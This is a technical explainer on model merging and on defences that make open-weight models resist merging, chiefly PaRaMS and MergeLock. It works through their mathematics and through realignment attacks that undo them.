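# Open-weight models engineered to resist merging

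## Model merging and what it takes to block it

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as involving no further training, which is why it takes little compute. If a model that is good at mathematics and another that is good at writing code descend from the same parent model, someone can download both and add them together on an ordinary processor to get a single model that does both.

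An unmergeable model is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that its owner has altered so that it works as before on its own, but merging it with another model produces something close to useless. Researchers have proposed such alterations since March 2025, mostly so that a company can publish a model without others absorbing its skills into their own products. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposed the first defence, PaRaMS, which shuffles neurons and rescales attention heads. The paper put the number of merged models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, at nearly 30,000.

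### Fine-tuning, averaging and task arithmetic

Merging starts from a base model, a large network that a laboratory has trained on general data and published, such as Llama for text or CLIP for images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of specialised examples and usually changes the base model's weights only slightly. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured this change in fine-tuned language models in *Language Models are Super Mario* and found that most weights had moved by no more than about 0.002. Continued pre-training, a further round of the large-scale training that produces a base model, moved them much further, by around 0.03.

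Write θ_base for the full list of the base model's weights and θ_i for the list after fine-tuning on task i. The difference between them is the update, which the merging literature also calls a task vector:

τ_i = θ_i − θ_base

The update is as long as the model itself, with one number for every weight, and it holds everything that fine-tuning changed.

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, with different training settings each time. The usual practice is to keep only the best model, which here scored 80.38%. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%. Adding models to the average one at a time, and keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, gave 81.03%. The averaged model is no larger or slower than any one of the models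 in it. With a bigger base model, the same method reached 90.94%, a record at the time.

Those 72 models had all learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged models that had learned different ones, using the formula on which most later methods rest:

merged weights = θ_base + λ × (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n)

The number λ is the merging coefficient. With a single update and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model, and with n updates and λ = 1/n, it gives the plain average of the n fine-tuned models. In other cases, people choose λ by trying values on held-out data.

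Ilharco and colleagues tried this on CLIP models for eight image tasks, from satellite photographs to traffic signs. Merging two of them kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting update from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. One of their smaller experiments comes close to what the defences are supposed to prevent. They took 427 compatible models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face and tried adding each one's update to their own text classifiers. The best additions raised the average score over four tasks only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, but required none of the uploaders' training data.

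Tests of the defences often use three refinements that keep the formula but adjust its inputs. Updates for different tasks can push the same weight in opposite directions, and a change that matters for one task can be diluted by unimportant changes in the other updates. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the largest entries of each update (the top 20% in the standard recipe), chooses a sign for each weight by comparing the totals of the positive and negative entries, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE, by Yu and colleagues, deletes a random fraction p of each update and multiplies the remainder by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% and sometimes 99% of an update with little harm. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single λ with a separate coefficient for each task or layer, and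 tunes these coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test examples as confident as possible.

All of these methods lose some accuracy. On eight image tasks with a small CLIP model, Yang and colleagues report average accuracies of 69.1% for task arithmetic, 72.9% for TIES and 80.1% for AdaMerging, compared with 88.9% for a single model trained on all eight tasks together. Larger models lose less. With a bigger version of CLIP, Yadav and colleagues got 84.5% from task arithmetic and 86.0% from TIES, while the separate specialists averaged 94.2%. An ordinary merge can therefore be ten or twenty points below the specialists even without a defence, so a fair test of a defence compares its effect with the accuracy of that ordinary merge.

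### The two parts of a transformer block

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word fragment or image patch), and outputs a revised sequence. The defences alter weights in two parts of the block.

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately:

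FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the token's vector, typically to four times its width, and each number in the expanded vector is a hidden unit, or neuron. The function σ applies to each neuron separately. The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. W₂ combines the neurons back into a vector of the original width, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets.

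Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn each token's vector into a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares fix how much the first token takes from each of the others. The value matrix W_V determines what it takes, and the output matrix W_O carries the result back into the main sequence. If X holds all the token vectors as rows, and d is the length of a key, one head computes

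softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V W_O

In this formula, W_Q appears only in a product with W_K, and W_V only in a product with W_O. No nonlinearity separates the matrices in either pair, whereas σ separates W₁ from W₂. MergeLock, the second published defence, relies on this difference (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Model Unmerging*).

### Why merging works

It is not obvious that merging should work. A network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, and averaging two good sets of weights often produces a useless model.

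In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) worked out when the weights of two trained networks can be averaged without a large rise in error. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in different random orders, then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. For all but the smallest network, copies trained separately from the random starting weights had a barrier so high that the networks between them did no better than guessing. Copies that separated only after some shared training had almost no barrier. The shared training needed was 3% of the total for one small image network (ResNet-20) and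 about 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50).

Fine-tuned models share far more than that, because they all inherit the base model's training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a pretrained image model twice on the same new data and found no barrier between the results. Two networks trained on that data from scratch had a clear barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights. They described the fine-tuned pair as lying in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss (the quantity that training reduces) stays low on the straight line between any two models. On photographs, the pair trained from scratch was also much further apart, at a distance of 815 compared with 193 for the fine-tuned pair. On chest X-rays the distances were much closer, at 255 and 200, but the barrier was still there, so distance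 alone does not determine whether two models will merge.

A shared basin explains well why models that do the same task can be averaged. Merging models that do different tasks also requires each update to leave the other tasks unaffected. Ilharco and colleagues observed that updates for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, and they suggested that this keeps interference low. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) defined a more exact condition, weight disentanglement, in which each update changes what the model does on its own task's inputs and has little effect on other inputs. They found this to be the crucial factor in whether task arithmetic works.

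Fine-tunes of one base model do not always share a basin. Wortsman and colleagues warned that a high learning rate, meaning large steps during fine-tuning, can carry a model into a different one. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that in language tasks, fine-tunes may settle into a small set of basins instead of a single one. Some unprotected models will therefore merge badly. Still, the defence literature is built on the premise of a shared basin. MergeBarrier, the defence Li, Pan and colleagues present in *Do Not Merge My Model!* (2025), is meant to remove the low-loss line between a protected model and its relatives, and Wei and colleagues aim to push the protected model out of the basin.

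### One function, many weight settings

Moving a model out of its basin is useful only if the model still works afterward. This is possible because very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

A network with two neurons is enough to show it. Let the input be a single number x, the hidden weights (1, −1), the activation ReLU and the output weights (1, 1). The network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

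because the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Now swap the two neurons. The hidden weights become (−1, 1), the output weights are still (1, 1), and the network still computes |x| for every input. But average the original with the swapped copy and the hidden weights become (0, 0). The merged network outputs 0 whatever the input. Two perfect networks, identical in behaviour, have averaged to nothing. All along the line between them the damage is gradual: a network a fraction t of the way across computes |1 − 2t| × |x|, which shrinks to zero at the midpoint and then recovers.

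The example also shows how the swap affects task arithmetic. Suppose the base model had hidden weights (0.9, −0.9), and the owner's fine-tuning added a small update of (0.1, −0.1). After the swap, a free-rider who subtracts the base model gets an update of (−1.9, 1.9), which is nineteen times as large and in the opposite direction. Adding half of it to the base model gives hidden weights of (−0.05, 0.05) and an output of 0.05|x|. Adding all of it gives back the swapped network, which works. In the eight-task tests of Yang and colleagues, task arithmetic did best with a coefficient of λ = 0.3, well inside the range where the swap is destructive. At λ = 1 the owner's skill would survive, but the free-rider's own small update would be applied to the wrong neurons.

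In a real feed-forward layer, the reordering is a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the layer's output unchanged, because σ treats every neuron alike, so P can be moved outside σ, where Pᵀ cancels it. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted about 10^55109 equivalent orderings of ResNet-50, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

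Researchers had known of this symmetry since at least 1990, but its connection with merging is more recent. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks produced by standard training would be linearly connected if their neurons were first put into matching order. On this view, two networks trained separately fail to average mainly because they keep similar features in different places. Ainsworth and colleagues supplied algorithms that look for the matching order. The fastest goes through the layers one by one, pairing the two networks' neurons so that their weights are as similar as possible across the whole layer, and repeats until nothing changes. It needs no data and typically finishes in seconds to a few minutes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, reordering removed the entire barrier between independently trained wide networks. On ImageNet it removed 67% of the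 barrier. A later correction in *REPAIR* (2022), which renormalizes the merged network's activations, cut the barrier between reordered ResNet-50 models from 76% to 20%.

This work was meant to make merging easier, but the defences use it to make merging harder. Fine-tunes of the same base model don't normally need their neurons reordered before merging, because they inherit the base model's order. *Linear Connectivity* applied the matching algorithm to the neurons within attention heads of its fine-tuned language models, and the algorithm left every neuron where it was. A defender can deliberately scramble the inherited order, but the matching algorithms are public, so anyone who wants to merge the model can use them to try to undo the scrambling.

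Attention weights can be changed much more freely. For any invertible matrix A of the right size, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged, because A and its inverse cancel. The same trick works for W_V and W_O. As an example with single numbers instead of matrices, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 have a product of 6. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives weights of 20 and 0.3, and the product is still 6. But averaging these with the original weights gives 11 and 1.65, which have a product of 18.15.

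A change like this, which alters the weights but leaves the output the same for every input, is called a function-preserving transformation. The number of permutations is finite, though extremely large, while the invertible matrices form a continuous family. Wang and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity σ restricts the feed-forward layer to permutations, because a general matrix does not commute with σ. This is slightly too strict for ReLU, where one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Smoother functions do not allow this rescaling.

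### What the defender must achieve, and against whom

The papers on unmergeable models mostly share one scenario, which Wei and colleagues set out first. A defender fine-tunes a public base model on specialised data and publishes the result. A free-rider downloads it, intending to merge it with their own model, fine-tuned from the same base, against the defender's wishes. The free-rider can read and edit every weight but lacks the computing power for retraining or distillation (training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one). The defender controls the weights only until publication and never sees the free-rider's model, so the protection has to work whichever model the free-rider uses.

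Two requirements follow. The first concerns standalone accuracy, how well the protected model performs by itself. Wei and colleagues state it in the strictest possible form: if f(x, θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on input x, θ_def the defender's original weights and θ̂_def the protected ones, then

f(x, θ̂_def) = f(x, θ_def) for every x

A function-preserving transformation leaves the model's outputs unchanged by construction, apart from rounding. Not every defence does. MergeBarrier uses an approximation in its feed-forward layers, and Li and colleagues require only that the loss of accuracy be negligible.

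The second requirement concerns merged accuracy, the performance of the merged model on the defender's task. It must be far lower when the free-rider merges the protected weights than when the free-rider merges the original ones:

Perf(merge with θ̂_def) ≪ Perf(merge with θ_def)

The formula uses an ordinary merge as the baseline, which is appropriate because ordinary merges also lose a lot of accuracy. It doesn't specify how much lower the accuracy must be, and it doesn't cover the free-rider's own task. A merge that destroyed the defender's skill but preserved the free-rider's would therefore satisfy it, although Wang and colleagues want the merged model to do badly on everything.

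This scenario depends on both models coming from the same base. Wei and colleagues assume a common base because without one, merging "would inherently fail", and the experiments with networks trained from scratch mostly support them. Adding weights one by one requires identical architectures, and Ilharco and colleagues ran all of their tests on models from a shared starting point. Reordering neurons can rescue some merges between unrelated networks, though its clearest successes are with small image classifiers. A defender therefore only needs to block merges between models that share a base. This means changing a model's weights so that it merges as badly as an unrelated model would, while keeping its behavior exactly the same.

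How hard that is depends on what else the free-rider has. Li and colleagues assume the free-rider has the base model and the papers describing the defences, as well as the protected weights. This is the more realistic assumption, because the base model is public and task arithmetic cannot be done without it. Fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so the free-rider can also use the base model to see roughly what each protected weight was before the defender changed it.

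## PaRaMS: shuffling neurons and rescaling attention heads

PaRaMS (parameter rearrangement and random multi-head scaling) applies two transformations to a trained model without changing its outputs. It reorders the neurons in each feed-forward layer and multiplies the attention weights by random numbers that cancel in pairs. Wei and colleagues released it in March 2025 and presented it that October at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Model owners could already embed a watermark or fingerprint to help prove afterwards that someone had merged their model. Wei and colleagues call PaRaMS the first proactive defence because it is meant to make the merge itself fail.

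The owner runs PaRaMS once, without data or further training, using only the fine-tuned weights, the base model's weights and a range for the random numbers. On a desktop computer with a professional graphics card, Wei and colleagues protected a small CLIP model in 57 seconds and a larger one in 173 seconds. Fine-tuning the same models took 2.6 and 7.8 hours.

### Finding the worst order for the neurons

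Every reordering of a feed-forward layer's neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the defender can pick whichever order does most damage to a merge. Wei and colleagues pick the one that puts the layer's weights as far as possible from the base model's:

maximise over P: ‖θ_base − P(θ_def)‖²

Here θ_base and θ_def are the weights of one layer in the base model and the fine-tuned model, P(θ_def) is the fine-tuned layer after reordering, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The defender never sees the free-rider's model, so the base model stands in for it.

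Multiplying out the square gives

‖θ_base‖² + ‖P(θ_def)‖² − 2 θ_base · P(θ_def)

Reordering a list of numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares, so the first two terms are the same for every P. Only the dot product varies, and the smallest dot product gives the greatest distance. It splits into one contribution per neuron. If fine-tuned neuron j moves into the position of base neuron i, it contributes

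s(i, j) = (incoming weights of base neuron i) · (incoming weights of fine-tuned neuron j) + (outgoing weights of base neuron i) · (outgoing weights of fine-tuned neuron j)

This number measures how alike the two neurons are. The defender has to give every neuron its own position so that the total is as small as possible.

This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning n jobs to n workers at the lowest total cost. A layer with n neurons has n! possible orders, too many to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm (1955) finds the best order exactly, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. Wei and colleagues used this formulation to move two models apart, adapting it from Ainsworth and colleagues, who had used it to bring two models together.

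The defender's version of the problem is also easier. Ainsworth and colleagues had to reorder all the layers of a network jointly, because reordering one layer's neurons also rearranges the next layer's inputs. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, and settled for an approximate solution. In a transformer, the neurons inside a feed-forward layer connect to nothing outside it, so each layer is a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly.

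In the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the hidden weights were (0.9, −0.9) in the base model and (1, −1) after fine-tuning, and the output weights were (1, 1) in both. If the neurons stay in place, each contributes 0.9 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.9, for a total of 3.8. If they swap, each contributes 0.9 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The algorithm picks the swap because its total is lower, which raises the squared distance from the base model from 0.02 to 7.22.

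In a large layer, searching for the worst order may not add much. If the weights of two randomly chosen neurons are close to orthogonal, as long lists of numbers often are, any thorough shuffle already brings the total near zero, and the worst order only pushes it somewhat below that.

### Rescaling the attention heads

For each attention head, the defender draws two diagonal matrices, A and B, whose diagonal entries are random numbers from a chosen range. The new weights are

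W_Q → W_Q A,  W_K → W_K A⁻¹

W_V → W_V B,  W_O → B⁻¹ W_O

Multiplying by a diagonal matrix scales each coordinate by its own number. Coordinate 1 of every query might become ten times larger and coordinate 1 of every key ten times smaller, so their product stays the same and so does the attention score. (The March 2025 version of the paper put A on the wrong side of the queries, where it does not cancel. The formulas here follow the corrected ones in the supplement to the conference paper.)

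Averaging with the original weights upsets this balance. In the example with a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, scaling by 10 turned the averaged product from 6 into 18.15, about three times too much. In general, if the defender scaled a coordinate by a, averaging the protected weights with the originals multiplies that coordinate's part of the score by

(1 + a)(1 + 1/a) / 4 = (2 + a + 1/a) / 4

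This factor is 3.025 for a = 10 or a = 1/10 but only 1.125 for a = 2, and for a = 1 nothing changes. The protection therefore depends on drawing at least some numbers far from 1.

Because each coordinate gets a different factor, the merge also changes which tokens a head attends to. Suppose a head has two coordinates and the current token's query is (2, 1). One earlier token has the key (3, 4), which gives a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Another has the key (1, 10), which gives 12. After division by √2 and the softmax, the second token gets about 80% of the attention. Now suppose the defender scaled only the first coordinate, by 10, and a free-rider averages the result with the original weights. The merge multiplies the first coordinate's contribution by 3.025, so the first token's score becomes 3.025 × 6 + 4 = 22.15 and the second's becomes 3.025 × 2 + 10 = 16.05. The second token's share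 drops to about 1%. There is no softmax between the value and output matrices, so the factor there directly inflates what each coordinate adds to the head's output.

Either transformation is enough to ruin a merge. With a larger CLIP model fine-tuned to recognise cars, Wei and colleagues found an average merged accuracy of 5.90% after shuffling alone, 10.92% after scaling alone and 4.99% after both. Shuffling probably does more harm because the merge then combines each neuron with an unrelated one, while scaling changes only the size of each coordinate and leaves its pattern of weights intact. The intact pattern also makes the scaling easy to undo.

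### What happened to the merged models

The main experiment used small CLIP models, each fine-tuned on one of seven image datasets: cars, aerial scenes (RESISC45), satellite images of land use (EuroSAT), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST) and textures (DTD). Wei and colleagues merged every pair by task arithmetic with a merging coefficient of 0.8, protecting each model in turn, for a total of 42 protected merges.

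Without protection, merging the cars model with the aerial model gave 70.29% accuracy on cars and 94.24% on aerial scenes. With a protected cars model, the figures were 0.51% and 2.13%. The datasets have 196 and 45 classes, so random guessing would give 0.51% and 2.22%. In every merge, protection lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 65 points or more.

The merged model fails at the free-rider's own task as well as the defender's, because mixing unrelated neurons in every layer damages the network for all inputs. This makes the defence a stronger deterrent, since the free-rider ends up with a worse model than the one they started with.

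Wei and colleagues also varied the merging coefficient and the number of models merged. With a protected EuroSAT model and coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8, merged accuracy stayed below 25%, whereas unprotected merges stayed above 60%. These tests did not extend to a coefficient of 1, where the defender's skill might well survive, though the free-rider would gain little over using the protected model itself. They also merged an MNIST model with one to six others at a coefficient of 0.3. Without protection, average accuracy fell from about 85% for two models to 63% for seven. When one of the models was protected, average accuracy was around 6 or 7% throughout.

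More refined merging methods did no better. Wei and colleagues tried plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging, each with and without DARE, on three sizes of CLIP model. Even AdaMerging, which tunes its coefficients to the data, fell from 74.01% and 90.67% on the cars and aerial pair without protection to 0.61% and 2.52% with it. Coefficients only scale the updates, so no choice of them can put the neurons back in order.

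To test whether the protected model had left the shared basin, Wei and colleagues fed inputs to a merged model and compared each layer's output with the average of its two parents' outputs. When the parents share a basin, the merged model's output tends to be close to that average. It was much less similar after protection, which fits the explanation, although they show this for only one pair of models.

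### Image generators and language models

The image-generation test comes closest to what hobbyists do. Wei and colleagues downloaded fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, from Hugging Face and merged them by task arithmetic. They generated 1,000 images for each of two prompts and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the text. On one prompt, the defender's model alone scored 0.329 before protection and 0.331 after. Merging the unprotected model gave a score of 0.342, while merging the protected one gave 0.128 and images that were almost pure noise. On the other prompt, protection cut the merged model's score from 0.339 to 0.082.

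For text, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on two classification tasks, Emotion and Twitter, and merged each result with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned all the weights in some of these models and used LoRA adapters for others. LoRA keeps the base model fixed and, for each matrix it adapts, trains two thin matrices whose product is the change in the weights.

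| Task and type of merge | Merged accuracy, unprotected | Merged accuracy, PaRaMS |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, full weights | 97.6% | 21.4% |
| Emotion, adapters | 96.1% | 52.7% |
| Twitter, full weights | 95.3% | 35.8% |
| Twitter, adapters | 95.2% | 61.2% |

The protection is much weaker for adapters. An adapter has no feed-forward neurons of its own to shuffle, so Wei and colleagues could only scale it, multiplying one of its two thin matrices by a diagonal matrix and the other by that diagonal matrix's inverse.

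The adapter version also has a flaw that the accuracies don't show. It uses a diagonal matrix D to turn the thin matrices U and V into UD and D⁻¹V, whose product is still UV. The scaling can therefore harm a merge only if the free-rider adds the two adapters' U matrices and V matrices separately. A free-rider who multiplies out each adapter first and then adds the products gets exactly the unprotected merge. This takes one matrix multiplication per adapted matrix and no knowledge of D. The gap is serious because many people publish fine-tuned language models as adapters.

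### The authors' own attack

Full-weight protection takes a little more work to undo. Wei and colleagues considered what they call an adaptive free-rider, who knows how PaRaMS works and knows that the owner has used it on a particular model. In a realignment attack, this free-rider tries to reverse the transformation before merging.

For the feed-forward layers, the free-rider solves the defender's assignment problem with the opposite goal. The defender looked for the order with the greatest distance from the base model, and the free-rider looks for the order with the smallest:

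minimise over P′: ‖θ_base − P′(θ̂_def)‖²

where θ̂_def now stands for the protected layer. In the two-neuron example, the free-rider sees hidden weights of (−1, 1) and compares them with the base model's (0.9, −0.9). Swapping them gives a total similarity of 3.8 and leaving them alone gives 0.2, so the free-rider swaps them back. This works because fine-tuning changes neurons so little. A fine-tuned neuron normally remains far more like the base neuron it came from than like any other, wherever the defender has put it. For the same reason it hardly matters how the defender chose the order.

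For the attention heads, the free-rider estimates the scaling by least squares:

minimise over diagonal A′: ‖W_Q,base − Ŵ_Q A′‖²

Each coordinate has just one unknown number, and a whole column of weights from which to estimate it. Suppose a column of the query matrix was (1.98, 1.01) in the base model and fine-tuning changed it to (2, 1). The defender multiplied it by 10 and published (20, 10). The best single factor for getting from the published column back to the base column is

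(20 × 1.98 + 10 × 1.01) / (20² + 10²) = 0.0994

Multiplying by this factor gives (1.988, 0.994), which is within 1% of the fine-tuned weights and keeps their two-to-one ratio exactly. The free-rider divides the matching key column by the same factor, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. The same method works on the value and output matrices.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on a small CLIP model fine-tuned on SVHN, which they merged with models for the six other tasks at a coefficient of 0.3. Merged accuracy was 84.13% without protection and 7.12% with it. When the free-rider realigned the protected model before merging, accuracy returned to 80.32%.

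Wang and colleagues later found an even more complete recovery in pairwise merges on eight datasets. For the SVHN model, average accuracy over its merges was 88.9% without protection, 15.3% with PaRaMS and 88.9% after realignment. For each of the eight protected models, realignment restored average accuracy to within 0.3 percentage points of the unprotected level. Wang and colleagues designed a competing defence, so they had an incentive to make PaRaMS look weak, but their result agrees with what Wei and colleagues had already reported about their own method.

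### Zeroing a tenth of the weights

Wei and colleagues responded with a variant that adds a step they call dropout-based pruning. After shuffling and scaling, the defender sets a randomly chosen 10% of the weights to zero.

| Published SVHN model | Merged as published | Realigned, then merged |
|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 7.12% | 80.32% |
| PaRaMS with 10% of weights zeroed | 7.01% | 64.35% |

The adaptive free-rider now ends up about 20 points below the unprotected merge, but legitimate users get a model that makes about 45% more mistakes, with standalone accuracy down from 97.46% to 96.33%. The variant also gives up the main attraction of PaRaMS, which was that the protected model's output matched the original's on every input. These figures are for one image classifier, and zeroing a tenth of the weights could do more or less harm to a large language model.

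Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness, which makes the original arrangement harder to recover. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain. A neuron in these models has hundreds of incoming weights, so even with a tenth of them set to zero, it should still resemble its base counterpart much more than it resembles any other neuron. The gain more likely comes from the zeros' effect on the merge. At each zeroed position, subtracting the base model gives an update equal to minus the entire base weight. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 then removes 30% of that base weight, which damages every task, however well the neurons line up.

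If the defender sets a random tenth of the weights to zero, the free-rider can repair most of the damage. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so the free-rider can find the removed weights by looking for zeros. After realigning the model, the free-rider can replace each zero with the base model's weight at that position. The result is the fine-tuned model with a random tenth of its update missing. DARE deliberately deletes a much larger share of the update with little harm.

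The 64.35% is therefore the result of one particular attack, not an upper limit on what a free-rider can achieve. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, have since restored an SVHN model protected by this variant to 79.00%, compared with 83.25% for an unprotected merge.

### Whether free-riders need to know the method

Wei and colleagues accept that an adaptive free-rider gets around the basic version of PaRaMS, but they argue that it still has some value because the free-rider has to solve optimisation problems and "must have prior knowledge of our method".

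The optimisation takes little compute. The free-rider's assignment problems are the same size as the defender's, and the defender's whole procedure takes one to three minutes. The least-squares step for attention is a short calculation for each coordinate. Even a free-rider without the resources for retraining or distillation could easily carry out the realignment. Wei and colleagues also tested distillation, and it took longer than fine-tuning from scratch.

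The knowledge an attack requires is not hard to get either. The method appeared at a major conference, and Wei and colleagues have put their code on GitHub. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows the method and make security depend on a secret key. In PaRaMS the permutation and the scaling factors are the closest thing to a key, but the free-rider can estimate them from the public base model.

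A free-rider might still not realise that a model is protected. But a failed merge would make them suspicious, and comparing the model with its base would then reveal the protection, because the shift that ruins the merge is large and easy to see. In one fine-tuned model that Wang and colleagues measured, the query and key matrices were an average distance of 0.3 from the base model's before protection and 20.1 after PaRaMS.

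The free-rider doesn't have to check whether a model is protected, since realigning an unprotected model does little harm. Its neurons already match those of the base model, so realignment keeps them in the same order, and the estimated scaling factors are close to 1. Guo and colleagues attack models this way, without knowing which ones are protected. Someone could build realignment into merging software, and free-riders would then not need to know about PaRaMS.

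The argument does hold for casual free-riders as long as common merging tools lack such a step. Many people who merge models try combinations and keep whatever works. If one model ruins every merge, they will probably move on to another instead of finding out why. An owner who only wants to discourage that kind of reuse can apply basic PaRaMS with a minute of computing and no loss of accuracy. But a company that wants the valuable skills of another company's model has a strong reason to find out why the merge failed, and PaRaMS would delay it only briefly.

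## MergeLock: mixing attention weights with random invertible matrices

PaRaMS scales each attention coordinate by its own number, so a free-rider has only one unknown per coordinate to estimate. MergeLock, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2025, replaces the scaling with a full matrix that mixes all the coordinates of a head. It does not change the feed-forward layers. The owner applies it once, after fine-tuning, and needs no data or further training.

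### Why the protection moved to attention

The main reason is that the activation function σ limits the defender to little more than reordering neurons in the feed-forward layers. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 3 and −2, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If the defender publishes weights that compute the sum and difference of these inputs instead, the neurons receive 1 and 5, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. Undoing the mixing then gives 3 and −2, so the second neuron outputs −2 instead of 0.

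The defender can mix attention weights with any invertible matrix, which allows far more choice than PaRaMS does. Each head in the small CLIP model is 64 coordinates wide, so PaRaMS uses 64 numbers for a head's query-key pair, while MergeLock uses a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096.

No function-preserving transformation of plain attention can go much further than MergeLock. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a 2025 theorem on when two attention layers compute the same function. Under mild conditions that almost all weights satisfy, two layers do so only if one layer's weights can be turned into the other's by reordering the heads and applying one invertible matrix to each query-key pair and another to each value-output pair. MergeLock applies all of these transformations except the reordering of heads.

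Wang and colleagues also argue that attention is much the same in every transformer, whereas feed-forward layers vary. Some have gates that multiply neurons together, and others are split into many "experts", only a few of which run at a time. This argument is weaker because a defender can still reorder neurons in a gated layer or inside an expert, and because attention varies too. Many current language models rotate queries and keys according to each token's position, which rules out most choices of A.

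### How the matrices cancel

Let q = xW_Q + b_Q be one token's query and k = yW_K + b_K another token's key, where x and y are the two token vectors and b_Q and b_K are constant offsets. The attention score is qkᵀ, divided by √d. The owner picks an invertible matrix A and publishes

W_Q A,  b_Q A,  W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ,  b_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ

The published model computes the query qA and the key k(A⁻¹)ᵀ. Their product is

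(qA)(k(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = q A A⁻¹ kᵀ = q kᵀ

so every score stays the same. (The equations in the MergeLock paper drop a transpose from the key offset and from the output matrix, and as printed they cancel only for special choices of the matrices.)

A second invertible matrix B does the same for values and outputs. Each value vector v becomes vB, and W_O becomes B⁻¹W_O. The softmax only sets the weight on each value vector, so the weighted sum of the vectors vB is the old weighted sum times B, and B⁻¹ cancels B.

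In the two-coordinate head from the PaRaMS example, the query is (2, 1) and two earlier tokens have the keys (3, 4) and (1, 10), so the scores are 10 and 12. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), then A⁻¹ has the rows (−1, 2) and (1, −1). The protected model turns the query into (3, 5) and the keys into (5, −1) and (19, −9). The scores are 3 × 5 − 5 × 1 = 10 and 3 × 19 − 5 × 9 = 12, as before.

If a free-rider averages these weights with the original ones, the query becomes (2.5, 3) and the keys (4, 1.5) and (10, 0.5). The scores are now 14.5 and 26.5, and the second token's share of the attention rises from about 80% to more than 99.9%. In general, the averaged score is

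q × (2I + A + A⁻¹)/4 × kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This is the factor (2 + a + 1/a)/4 from PaRaMS with matrices in place of numbers. When A is diagonal, as in PaRaMS, the merge only stretches each coordinate. A full matrix also makes the first coordinate of the query act on the second coordinate of the key. In the example, the merged head treats the query (2, 1) as if it were (1.5, 2.5).

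### Building A, and the rounding problem

Wang and colleagues construct each matrix as a product,

A = R P D

where R is a random matrix, P a permutation and D a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. They draw new matrices for every head in every layer. The image half of the small CLIP model has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with an A and a B, which makes 288 matrices.

R probably provides most of the protection against merging. If its entries are drawn independently from one distribution, reordering its columns gives a matrix with the same distribution, so P adds nothing. D rescales the columns, which increases the distance from the base model.

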